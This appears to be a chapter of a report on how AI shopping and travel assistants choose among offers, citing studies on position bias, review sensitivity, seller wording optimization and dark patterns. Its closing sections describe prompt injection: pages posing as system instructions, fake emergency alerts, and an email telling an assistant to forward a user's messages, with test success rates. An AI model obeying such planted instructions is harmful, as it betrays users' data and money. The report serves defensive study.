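### How models handle conflicting sources

An assistant that reads the pages correctly must still report any real disagreement between them. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They gave three models sources that disagreed about 100 contentious topics and asked for a three-paragraph report on each topic. Another model then split each report into individual claims and compared every claim with every source.

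About half the claims were supported by at least one source and contradicted by another. The share was 51.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. A brief instruction to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts reduced it only to 50.4%, and a detailed set of rules reduced it to 50.2%. The detailed rules made the result slightly worse for Qwen3-32B.

These figures don't directly measure errors in hotel prices. The topics were matters of opinion, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. The scoring could also penalize a fair report such as "A reports X; B reports Y", which is the format users need for prices. The grader could split that sentence into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicted.

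Pointing out specific conflicts worked better than general instructions. In a second experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions using search results, then tried again after receiving a list of conflicts between their answers and the sources. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, but GPT-4.1 Mini's rose by only one percentage point. On questions with a listed conflict, Gemini corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed about 3% of its right answers to wrong ones.

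In an example that Liu and colleagues discuss, a model correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, then switched to the wrong answer because several seemingly authoritative sources supported it. The same could happen with prices if five comparison sites have saved the same expired fare. The assistant should give more weight to the price at the airline's checkout than to the number of sites that agree.

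### How often travelers find mistakes

Surveys show that wrong details are a common experience, though they can't show how often any one answer is wrong. Greetwell (2026), a company that sells tours, commissioned a survey of 1,000 US leisure travelers in August 2026. Of the 485 who had used or tried AI for travel, 55% had received at least one faulty recommendation:

| Problem | Share of AI users |
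|---|---|
| Wrong prices, hours or other details | 27% |
| Fully booked or unavailable | 21% |
| Wrong for what they asked | 17% |
| A place, tour or activity that didn't exist | 16% |
| A business that had closed permanently | 10% |

Travelers could report more than one problem. The 27% combines wrong prices with wrong opening hours, so the share who saw a wrong price may be much lower. It also includes people who saw only one mistake in many requests. Travelers could only report mistakes they noticed, and someone who overpaid because the assistant missed a cheaper rate might never find out.

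Food Drink Destinations' *What the Data Says About How Travelers Really Use AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 52% of dissatisfied users in a 2026 survey by Simon-Kucher, a consultancy, called the AI's answers incorrect. The figure is less alarming than it sounds because it covers only dissatisfied users, not everyone who used AI.

The site's two writers also let Gemini and Perplexity plan a trip across France, and in about 100 queries they found wrong restaurant hours, wrong menus and a wine tasting that didn't exist. They blame most of the errors on restaurants that publish inaccurate information about themselves. If the writers are right, a better model would repeat many of the same mistakes, and only a phone call or a recent review would catch them.

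### Comparing offers and re-checking the price

The following procedure deals with most of these problems:

1. Put every offer on the same terms, with the same dates, travelers, bags and room type, and work out one total in one currency. List the cancellation terms next to it.
2. Record the source and time of each figure, and mark any figure that the assistant calculated itself.
3. If two figures for the same offer conflict, use the one from the company that will charge the card.
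4. Open the checkout again just before payment and compare the total, dates and conditions with the record.
5. Stop if the total has moved by more than a limit the user set in advance.

For quote C, the record could read:

> A double room for two adults from Thursday to Tuesday costs $960 in total, including taxes and fees. The hotel's checkout page showed this price at 2:10 pm New York time. Cancellation is free until 11:59 pm hotel time, two days before arrival.

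A record like this prevents the merged offer, because the price and the cancellation terms have to come from the same page. It also shows how old the price is.

A booking platform may charge the card instead of the hotel or airline. If it does, its checkout shows what the travelers will pay, and a lower price on the hotel's own site is a separate offer. If the platform only passes on the booking and the hotel charges the card later, the assistant should also check the hotel's terms. Neither checkout will show the card issuer's fee, so the assistant has to add it.

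The assistant has to re-check prices right before paying because they can change while the user is deciding. It should re-check both the flights and the hotel before paying for either, since they share a budget. If the travelers choose C, the assistant can safely book the hotel first, because they can cancel it if the fare jumps.

The flights and quote C cost $2,340 together, which is $60 under budget. The travelers may want a lower limit on price increases, such as $20. A $20 increase would bring C to $980, and free cancellation would be worth the extra cost only if their chance of canceling were above about 4.5%. A large price drop should also make the assistant stop, since the new total may leave out a fee or be for a different room.

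When the price passes the limit, the assistant should give the user the new figures and wait, so that the eventual payment matches an amount the user has approved:

> The hotel has gone up from $960 to $985 since 2:10 pm. The whole trip would now cost $2,365, which is still within your $2,400. The nonrefundable rate was $935.76 when I checked a minute ago. Do you want to keep the refundable room, switch to the cheaper rate, or look at other hotels?

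## How assistants choose among offers

After the assistant has calculated total prices and dropped every offer that breaks a hard constraint, several offers may remain. One may cost less, another may have better reviews, and a third may allow cancellation. Unless the user has specified how much each of these differences is worth, the choice depends on how the model weighs them. It can also depend on irrelevant details, such as which offer was listed first.

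An assistant's choice among offers cannot be checked against a correct answer, so researchers randomly change one feature of an offer, such as its place on the page, and measure how often the assistant's choice changes.

### The ACES mock shop

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, tested how AI assistants choose products in a mock online shop called ACES. In the first round of tests, in August 2025, each page showed eight products of one kind, such as toothpaste or fitness watches, in two rows of four, and the assistant picked one to buy.

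The researchers made 500 such pages for each of eight product categories. On every page they shuffled the products' positions, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and gave some products a badge: "sponsored", "overall pick" (an endorsement by the shop) or a notice that few were left. Because the positions were random, products in the top row were no better on average than those in the bottom row, so if assistants still chose from the top row more often, its position was the reason.

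The shopping task in ACES was simpler than real shopping. The assistant couldn't read reviews or go to a second page, and it had no information about the shopper's tastes.

#### The choice model

To separate the effects, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice in economics. It gives each product on a page a score:

score = position + badges + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + product + chance

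- *Position* adds points for the top row and for each of the first three columns. The bottom row and the fourth column count as zero.
- *Badges* adds or subtracts points for each badge.
- *Price* enters as a logarithm, so a 10% increase has the same effect on a $10 item as on a $100 item. The number a is negative because higher prices put the assistants off.
- *Rating* adds b points per star.
- *Number of reviews* is also a logarithm, so going from 50 to 100 reviews counts as much as going from 500 to 1,000.
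- *Product* covers everything that stayed the same from page to page, such as the brand.
- *Chance* covers whatever the other terms can't predict.

The assistant picks the product with the highest score. If V is the score without the chance term, the probability of picking product j is:

P(j) = exp(V for product j) / sum of exp(V) over all eight products

An extra point multiplies a product's odds against any other product by about 2.7.

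### What a place in the top row was worth

All three models favored the top row, but they favored different columns. The table shows the estimated probability of selecting a product in each position on a page of eight identical products. Without a position effect, every figure would be 12.5%.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
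| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

The model also puts a price on the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving up from the bottom row added 1.224 points, and multiplying the price by m took away 1.623 × ln(m) points. The two cancel out when:

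ln(m) = 1.224 / 1.623 ≈ 0.754, so m = exp(0.754) ≈ 2.1

A seller in the top row could therefore charge about 2.1 times as much as in the bottom row and sell just as often. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same calculation gives exp(0.344/2.190), or 1.17 times. The method works for the other features too:

| Change to the offer | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| From bottom row to top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
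| "Overall pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" badge | −8% | −14% | −11% |

Each figure is the price change that would exactly offset the feature. A minus sign means the seller would have to cut the price to keep its sales.

The "overall pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, while the "sponsored" badge lowered it to 8% or 9%. The scarcity notice had little effect or a slightly negative one. Advertising can still work with assistants, because an advertiser usually gets a better position along with the "sponsored" badge. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added about nine times as many points as the badge removed.

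The response to ratings is harder to judge. A better rating is a sensible reason to choose a product, but a tenth of a star is a small difference to justify a third or more of the price. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found a similar sensitivity in more than 80,000 trials across 17 models. For 14 of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points. The paper points out that customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality as measured by more objective tests.

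#### Two hotels at $190 and $225

An offer's position on the page can outweigh a price difference that a traveler would care about. Suppose two hotels cost $190 and $225 a night and their other qualities balance out. Based on the ACES estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the $225 hotel over the $190 one 72% of the time if the $225 hotel were in the top row and the cheaper one directly below it, but only 18% of the time if they swapped places. Over five nights, the more expensive hotel would cost the traveler an extra $175.

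Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose the $225 hotel about half the time, even when that hotel had the better position. This is a rough illustration because the estimates are based on household products, not hotel rooms.

In a simpler kind of test in ACES, one product was the right choice because it was cheaper or better rated and otherwise no worse. The assistants of August 2025 sometimes failed to choose it when its advantage was small.

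### Telling the assistant to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, telling the assistant that position doesn't matter, but offers at the top of the page kept most of their advantage.

A second instruction, to ignore position and put price first, made the models much more sensitive to price and reduced the effect of the "overall pick" badge, though some position effect remained. A model can follow "price matters most to us" in a brief by giving more weight to a number it can see, but to follow "ignore position" it would have to correct for an influence it may not be able to detect.

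The researchers also replaced the web page with a plain data list, much like one an assistant would get from a programming interface (API). Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 now favored the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. The badges, which were ordinary data fields in this version, still shifted choices in the same direction. So an assistant that gets hotel offers through an API doesn't have to read web pages, but the order of the offers still affects its choice.

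### Newer models

The models in those experiments are more than a year old. The latest version of the ACES paper adds their successors from December 2025, and the team's poster, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues), lists Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The newer models do better on tests where one product is clearly best. They almost never failed those tests, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, a marketing guide that summarizes the results.

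Newer model versions still favored offers in certain positions, but the favored positions changed. According to the guide, the slot that GPT-4.1 favored most was the one GPT-5.1 favored least. The position effect reversed even between a Gemini model's preview and its final release. An operator that corrected for a bias toward the first slot could therefore make the bias worse after a model update.

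The favorite products changed as well:

| Product | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitbit Inspire watch, Anthropic models | 45% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Fitbit Inspire watch, OpenAI models | 25% (GPT-4.1) | 6% (GPT-5.1) |
| GPT-4.1's favorite phone case | 63% (GPT-4.1) | 5% (GPT-5.1) |

GPT-5.1 chose a different phone case 95% of the time, even though the products had not changed. A user who liked an assistant's hotel choices last month therefore can't count on similar choices after an update. There may be good reasons for the different choice, and a shopper who gets a decent case has no complaint.

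*A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) examines how signals on a page affect AI shoppers. The assistants chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the other signals were weak. When the assistants saw pictures of the offers, they chose by position almost every time.

### The same hotels at $247 or $393 a night

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) is the test closest to a real hotel booking. It gave 28 models 3,600 choices between two or three hotels, drawn from 179 New York hotels on four booking sites. Every option came with the same ten kinds of detail, including price, stars, neighborhood, review score and cancellation terms. The models saw each choice twice, with the options in a different order the second time.

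Five small models that anyone can download chose whichever hotel was listed first in 88% to 100% of cases. They were Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 0.6B and two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. A leading company is unlikely to build its main travel assistant on one of these, but a cheaper service might, and then whoever ordered the list would effectively choose the hotel.

The other 23 models responded to the hotels themselves and had weaker preferences for a particular position. The Qwen3 models in this group chose the first hotel only about 20% of the time, favoring later ones, while Mistral-Nemo 12B chose the first hotel 81% of the time.

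Even without a strong position effect, the models booked very different rooms. Given the same set of choices, GPT-5.4 paid an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, paid $393, a difference of $730 over five nights. In one case with two options, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a three-star hotel at $148 with a review score of 8.0, while Phi-4 Mini chose a four-star hotel at $281 with a score of 8.2.

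Kireyev used a logit model like the one in ACES to calculate how much each model would pay for one more point on the ten-point review scale:

value of a review point = (effect of a review point / effect of ln(price)) × $250

The $250 is a typical nightly rate. The formula needs one because, with a logarithm, an extra dollar matters less on an expensive room.

| Model | Value of one review point |
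|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $68 |
| GPT-5.4 | $107 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $222 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $500 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,071 |

The median was $269. Phi-4 Mini's value of $1,071 on a $250 room mostly means that price had little influence on its choices. The three GPT-5.4 models, all from one company, differ by a factor of almost five. If an operator switches to a smaller model to save money, its users may get more expensive hotels.

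More capable models chose more consistently, but they didn't all choose the same hotels, and models from the same company favored different chains. Of the 23 models that passed the position test, 11 favored all five major chains over a comparable independent hotel, though the number fell to seven after Kireyev adjusted for neighborhood. GPT-5.4 particularly favored Wyndham. Even after that adjustment, its odds of picking a Wyndham hotel were about 3.4 times those for a similar independent one. The data can't show whether this preference comes from the model's training text or from something else.

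The wording of the prompt also changed the dollar values. When Kireyev had the models reason in writing before answering, Phi-4 Mini's value for a review point fell from $1,020 to $147. Adding a short description of the client raised Gemma2 9B's value from $70 to $215. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

None of the models received a budget or a preference, so the results show what an assistant does without either. The brief for the example trip therefore states how much a central location is worth to the traveller. Kireyev also gave the models neat summaries to choose from. An assistant that has to search several sites and read their pages may behave differently.

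### Comparison with human shoppers

People favor the top of a list as well. This is hard to prove from ordinary sales, because booking sites tend to put good hotels first. When Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order, the higher positions still attracted more demand. Ursu measured the effect under both the random order and Expedia's usual ranking. Scrolling takes effort, and many people assume the site has already put the best offers at the top.

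*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared data on real shoppers with 7,000 sessions by five language models, looking separately at which listings each opened and which one each chose. The models opened more listings than people did, and rank had less effect on which ones they opened. By that measure, a platform's ranking has less influence when an assistant does the search.

The assistants were least likely to open listings in the middle of the list, whereas people's interest declined further down. Earlier research found that language models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long text, and this looks like the same problem. An assistant could pass over a good hotel in 12th place out of 25 and choose a worse one in 24th.

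An offer's position in the list affected the final choice mainly when the models reasoned little before acting. More reasoning reduced the neglect of offers in the middle in every model that showed it. So two people with the same assistant could get different hotels if one uses a faster, cheaper setting.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* compared AI models with people and found that the models responded more strongly to ratings, prices and persuasive messages. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, was 93 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it was the cheaper one.

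Kireyev's comparison suggests that models also give reviews more weight than people do. Published studies of real hotel prices and bookings estimate that a review point is worth between nothing and about $61 to people, less than the figure for any model whose value he could estimate well. But those studies used different methods, and no people have done the PriceBench tasks. A strong reaction also isn't always a mistake. A traveler who asks for the cheapest acceptable room wants an assistant that gives price a lot of weight.

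### When offers arrive one at a time

Offers sometimes arrive one by one instead of as a finished list. An assistant may write to several small hotels and get replies over the course of an hour, or query several APIs that respond at different speeds. The order of arrival then works like the order of a list.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied how assistants choose among offers in a simulated market built mostly at Microsoft. Each customer had an assistant, and each business had a language model that answered for it. A customer might want a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. The assistants could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive priced proposals, and pay. At the start, an assistant didn't know which businesses could meet the request or what they would charge, and the businesses didn't know the customer's budget.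 The customers and businesses were all invented, and the businesses were either Mexican restaurants or contractors.

The researchers compared the benefit that customers got from their purchases with the best possible result. The leading models came close only when the search was ideal and showed the assistant the right businesses. The benefit fell sharply as the market grew and searches returned more results.

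More choice should help, or at least do no harm, because an assistant could ignore the extra businesses. The drop suggests that the assistants didn't sort through the longer lists well enough to find the good matches. For the example trip, choosing from 100 hotels may therefore lead to a worse booking than choosing from ten, unless something narrows the list first.

All the models also strongly favored the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering quickly gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. If that ratio represents the odds that the first of two equally good proposals is chosen, the first would win 91% to 97% of the time. A family-run hotel that answers its email in the evening would then have little chance against a chain that replies automatically.

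A person may save time by accepting the first reasonable offer, but an assistant has less reason to do so because it loses almost nothing by waiting. It could set a deadline, collect every proposal that arrives before then, and compare them together. Waiting is a risk only when an offer might expire before the deadline, and the assistant can check for that.

These results, like the first ACES results, come from 2025 models. Bansal and colleagues also tested whether businesses could manipulate the assistants, a separate problem from the order of the offers.

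### Reducing the effect of position

A stronger model chooses more consistently and is less likely to miss an obvious bargain, but the next update can change which hotels it favors and how an offer's position affects its choices. Leaving less of the decision to the model is more dependable.

#### Filter by code first

A program can remove every offer that breaks a hard constraint before the model sees the list. The planning systems that did best on TravelPlanner used filters or checks of this kind. Shorter lists should also help with the problem in Magentic Marketplace, but the program has to shorten them by applying the user's conditions, not by keeping the first ten results.

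The program can delete distracting details too. In the plain data lists from ACES, "sponsored" and "overall pick" were separate fields, so one line of code would remove them. A badge left out of the model's input can't directly affect its choice. This is harder with browser control, where the badge is part of the page. The assistant would have to copy the price, rating and conditions into a table, then choose from that.

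Filtering doesn't determine which of the remaining offers to choose, and it depends on correct data. If the assistant misses a resort fee that puts a hotel over budget, the program will let that hotel through.

#### Score the offers by a stated rule

A formula picks the same offer whatever order the offers are listed in. One simple formula subtracts the value to the user of each offer's features from its all-in price, then picks the offer with the lowest result.

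Suppose a wider search finds four more hotels for the example trip. After paying for flights, the travelers have $1,020 left for the hotel. They would pay up to $30 extra a night, or $150 in all, to stay in the center, and they value free cancellation at $40.

| Hotel | All-in price | In the center | Free cancellation | Price minus value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | $1,010 | Yes | No | $860 |
| L | $960 | No | Yes | $920 |
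| M | $900 | No | No | $900 |
| N | $1,090 | Yes | Yes | Over the limit |

The rule selects K, although it is the most expensive hotel within the limit. K costs $110 more than M, so it is the better choice only if a central location is worth more than $22 a night to the travelers. If they would pay only $15 a night for it, M is the better choice.

A rule only works if someone supplies the numbers, and few people know what a tenth of a review point is worth to them. A formula also can't easily account for a review that mentions a nightclub downstairs. The model is better at reading that kind of detail, and it can report the nightclub separately and let the user decide how much it matters.

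In ACES, telling the models to put price first changed their choices a good deal, which is partial evidence that stated priorities work. An offer's position still had some effect because the model, rather than code applying a formula, made the final choice.

#### Shuffle the list and ask again

If the model has to judge, the program can show it the same offers in several orders. For two offers, the program uses both possible orders. For five, it can use five orders, moving each offer along one place each time so that every offer appears once in every position. This is quick because the assistant already has the data and doesn't need to search again.

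Researchers use the same method. *A Cue's Hidden Price* reports that balancing the order of the options removed the lean toward the first one from its combined results. But those results average thousands of choices, so the order could still affect a traveler's single choice.

Shuffling the offers removes the position bias, but it doesn't make the model a good judge of value. With the ACES estimates for Claude Sonnet 4, the model would choose the $190 hotel over the $225 one 28% of the time when the cheaper hotel is in the bottom row and 82% of the time when it is in the top row. Shuffling gives each hotel an equal chance of being in the top row, so the model would choose the cheaper one 55% of the time and the more expensive one 45%.

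For a single booking, shuffling the offers is more useful as a warning. If the assistant picks the same hotel in every order, the hotel's position didn't decide the result. If the choice changes with the order, the offers are close or the model isn't really comparing them, and the assistant should fall back on a rule or ask the user. The program needs to keep the result for each order because, as *A Cue's Hidden Price* notes, an assistant that always picks the first option also produces an even split, which could be mistaken for a tie between equally good offers.

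An assistant can also reason more before it chooses, and Wadi and Ma's results support this. The extra reasoning takes time and costs the operator more, so it makes sense to use it on the short list left after filtering.

#### Show the runners-up

Users can correct a poor choice only if they can see what else was available. GPT-4o's higher UserBench score with several recommendations assumed that someone would pick out the best one. A traveler can do that more easily if the assistant explains the differences. For the four hotels, it could write:

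> I suggest hotel K, which is in the center, costs $1,010 in total and is nonrefundable. Hotel M costs $900 but is half an hour's walk from the center, so K is the better choice only if being central is worth more than $22 a night to you. Hotel L costs $960, is also half an hour away, and has free cancellation. I left out hotel N because it would put the trip $70 over your budget.

People also tend to favor whatever comes first in a short list. Explaining the order helps, as does showing the price difference next to each alternative. The list should come from all the offers that passed the filter, not just the ones the model opened. Otherwise, a good hotel that the model skipped in the middle of the search results would be missing from the runners-up too.

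## How sellers influence the assistant's choice

The assistants in ACES favored certain positions on the page even though nobody in the mock shop was trying to exploit that habit. Real sellers have a reason to exploit it, and a hotel that loses bookings to a neighbor can find out what assistants respond to and change its page accordingly. Some of these changes help travelers, and others are fraud. The table shows what the outer hotel in the example trip could do, starting with the most accepted method.

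| Method | What the hotel might do | Effect on the travelers |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer listing | Include every fee in the price and state the cancellation deadline | They get a fairer comparison |
| Tuned wording | Rewrite a true description around what models favor | The hotel may win the booking although the room is the same |
| Fake reviews and credentials | Invent an award or happy guests | They pay for quality that doesn't exist |
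| Pressure and misleading design | Show a false countdown or pre-tick breakfast | They get a rushed choice or an extra charge |
| Prompt injection | Place a command to the assistant in the page's text | The assistant may stop following their instructions |

Writing clearer listings is the least controversial way for sellers to influence the assistant's choice, because it helps the assistant do its job. If a hotel states that its entrance has no steps, an assistant looking for step-free access can find that hotel. Otherwise, the assistant has to guess or rule out a suitable hotel.

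### One rewrite of a product description

Besbes and colleagues used ACES to test how rewording a product's description affects an assistant's choices. In each product category, an assistant first chose 200 times among the same eight products, whose positions changed every time. The researchers then randomly picked one product that had sold at least once. A second language model, acting for the seller, rewrote the description using a screenshot of the page, the product's features and the competitors' sales shares. Its instructions prohibited inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. The assistant then repeated the 200 choices with the products in the same positions as before, so only the description had changed.

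| Assistant's model | Average gain in sales share | Statistically significant gains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.69 points | Toilet paper (15.4), phone case (9.0) |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.64 points | Mousepad (21.8), office lamp (16.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.83 points | Phone case (23.6), toothpaste (9.0) |

In the other 75% of cases, the rewrite made no significant difference, so the averages come mostly from a few large gains. For Claude Sonnet 4, the two significant gains add up to more than the net total across all eight categories, so the other six products must have lost a little on average.

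The experiment could have missed small effects, though. If a product starts with an eighth of the sales, comparing 200 choices before with 200 after can reliably detect only changes of about 6.5 percentage points or more. A hotel that gained six points from there would get almost 50% more bookings, but the experiment might not have shown a significant change.

A seller risks little by rewriting a product's text, since a rewrite costs almost nothing and the seller can restore the old text if it fails. Besbes and colleagues tested only one rewrite per product, and they note that repeated rewriting, or rewriting by several sellers at once, could make the gains larger or smaller. Sellers can't all gain share at once, because the shares add up to 100%.

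### The business of optimizing for AI answers

Companies have long edited their web pages to rank higher in search results (search engine optimization). The equivalent for AI answers is generative engine optimization, or GEO. Pranjal Aggarwal, Vishvak Murahari and colleagues released the first academic study of GEO in 2023. They presented it in 2024 at KDD, a data science conference, according to *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026), which calls for a common way to evaluate GEO.

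According to *Agentic Share-of-Search* (2026), that first study found that changing how a page presents its content could make it up to 40% more visible in AI answers. In 2024, Kumar and Lakkaraju showed that adding strategic text to a product page could make a model more likely to recommend the product. *E-GEO* extended this research to product listings. Companies now sell tools that track how often ChatGPT and Perplexity mention a brand.

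Jin, Zeng and colleagues reported much larger effects in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). They added optimized text to the product information that a model receives from a search engine. They tested this method, CORE, on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok-3, using 15 Amazon product categories. On average, 80.3% of the products they promoted reached first place and 91.4% reached the top five. In a list of ten, chance would put a product first 10% of the time.

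These figures depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods on the same 729 targets and found that changing only the evaluation script could change the measured gain fivefold. The ranking of the methods was more stable and held across four models.

Their comparison also showed that sellers can influence a model without inside knowledge of it. When sellers didn't know the ranking system's instructions to its model, methods that used the model's internal weights worked worst, rewrites made without consulting the system did better, and repeatedly querying the live system and keeping what worked did best. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore offers little protection, because any hotel can ask a public assistant for recommendations and adjust its page.

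### Where persuasion becomes deception

Researchers disagree about how much of this is legitimate. Nimase and colleagues describe content rewriting as "white-hat", a term from computer security for methods that stay within the rules. Yu, Zeng and Jin (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, are stricter. Their system looks for manipulation by scoring five persuasion devices:

- appeals to authority
- social proof, or evidence that other people like the product
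- scarcity and urgency
- comparisons with competitors
- a story built to lead the reader to a conclusion

Honest advertising uses all five. For example, a hotel might truthfully write that it is "the closest hotel to the station at this price", a comparison the travelers would probably want to know. But the method behind a rewrite isn't enough reason to approve it either, since a careful rewrite can mislead by leaving out the building site next door.

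*SafeGEO* (2026) suggests looking at whether the assistant's recommendation harms the user. It points out that earlier studies mostly measured how visible a product became, without checking for such harm. For example, travelers aren't harmed if tuned wording helps the best hotel win the booking.

A practical test of a seller's claim is whether it is true and whether the travelers would want the assistant to consider it. A true statement that the entrance has no steps passes. A real award fails the second part if every applicant receives it. Many sites publish prices in a machine-readable form, so text that only software can see isn't automatically suspect. But a hidden instruction to choose the hotel fails because it gives the assistant no information about the room.

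Disclosure could also help, and *Position* (2026) argues that governance of GEO should focus partly on it. But almost every seller writes its listing to attract customers, so most listings could soon carry an "optimized for AI" label, which would then give the assistant very little information.

### Fake reviews, credentials and warnings

Bansal and colleagues tested outright deception in Magentic Marketplace, their simulated market of restaurants and contractors. They list six strategies, one of which is an honest description for comparison. In the other five, the business added one of the following to its description:

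- **False authority:** invented awards and certifications
- **False social proof:** invented reviews and customer numbers
- **Fear of loss:** warnings about food poisoning and wasted money at competing businesses
- **Basic prompt injection:** text posing as a system instruction to choose the business
- **Strong prompt injection:** a fake emergency alert with invented scandals about competitors

The models differed greatly:

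| Model | Fake credentials, reviews and warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The strong version had some effect in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Raised payments to the deceptive business | Often redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Raised payments, especially with fake credentials and reviews | Often redirected all payments |
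| Qwen3-14B | Completed too few payments to judge | Completed too few payments to judge |

The exact order of the most resistant models is uncertain. A web summary by Bansal and colleagues names Claude Sonnet 4, not 4.5, as the model that resisted everything, and one of its captions describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash. In both versions, GPT-4o and the two small open models were easy to manipulate with prompt injection.

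The assistants in this test had no outside source to check, so a model that resisted a fake award may have given little weight to any business's praise of itself, rather than recognized the award as fake. Such a model might also have ignored a real award, but the experiment included no restaurant with one.

The fake reviews were also in the business's own description, where an assistant has good reason to distrust them. On a booking platform, fake reviews raise the hotel's score, which looks like independent evidence. In Kireyev's hotel tests, GPT-5.4 acted as if one more point on the ten-point review scale were worth $107 a night. By that estimate, a hotel that used fake reviews to raise its score by half a point could charge about $53 more a night and be just as attractive to the assistant.

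### Misleading page design

Some sellers design their pages to steer customers, for example by making the button that declines insurance hard to find. Designers call such tricks dark patterns. The tricks mainly target people, but an assistant that controls a browser has to use the same pages.

Ibrahim and Bianchi (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, tested six web-using assistants with three language models. A single dark pattern on a page worked on the assistants 41% of the time on average. Changing a pattern's appearance or underlying code, or putting several patterns on one page, changed how often they worked.

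If three patterns each worked 41% of the time, independently of one another, at least one would work in about 79% of bookings (1 − 0.59³). Real patterns may interact, so this is only a rough guide to how the risk could grow during a long checkout.

An assistant can reach the user's goal and still fall for a dark pattern. If it books the right room for the right nights but accidentally adds $60 of insurance, a test that checked only the room and dates would count the attempt as a success. *DECEPTICON* (2025) therefore recorded both whether the assistant reached the goal and whether the pattern worked for each attempt.

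The study also ran each of its artificial tasks on a version of the page without the dark pattern. This helps separate the pattern's effect from ordinary carelessness, which can also lead an assistant to buy unwanted insurance. Researchers can't make this comparison on a real seller's site because they can't remove the pattern.

### Prompt injection

Unlike persuasion, which is meant to change the assistant's opinion of a hotel, prompt injection is meant to replace the travelers' instructions, so it can do much more damage than a bad hotel booking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the user's recent messages. An assistant asked to summarize the inbox may read those instructions and follow them. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing anything about them.

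Someone other than the seller may also carry out the attack. In its discussion of defenses, Anthropic notes that every web page, embedded document and advertisement could carry an attack. For example, an honest hotel's page might contain a malicious guest review. A browser assistant is particularly useful to attackers because it can open other sites, fill in forms and download files.

#### What the laboratories' tests show

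The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in tests of recent models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 come from two VentureBeat articles, those for Opus 5 from The Decoder, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
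| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, up to 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser use, per attempt, no safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser use, per attempt, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
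| GPT-5.6 Sol | Commands hidden in content the model reads | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Commands typed directly by a user | 0.05% |

The 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol is more relevant to a traveler than the 0.05%, because a dishonest seller would put the command on a page. The 3.77% isn't directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5 because the attacks and the number of attempts differ.

Resistance to prompt injection has clearly improved. Anthropic reports that it was among the areas where Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in its safety tests for assistants. Even so, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and attackers may invent methods the tests didn't include. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

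With Opus 4.8, safeguards in the product around the model reduced successful attacks from 31.5% to 0.5%. A travel company that builds its own assistant on a leading model doesn't automatically get those safeguards.

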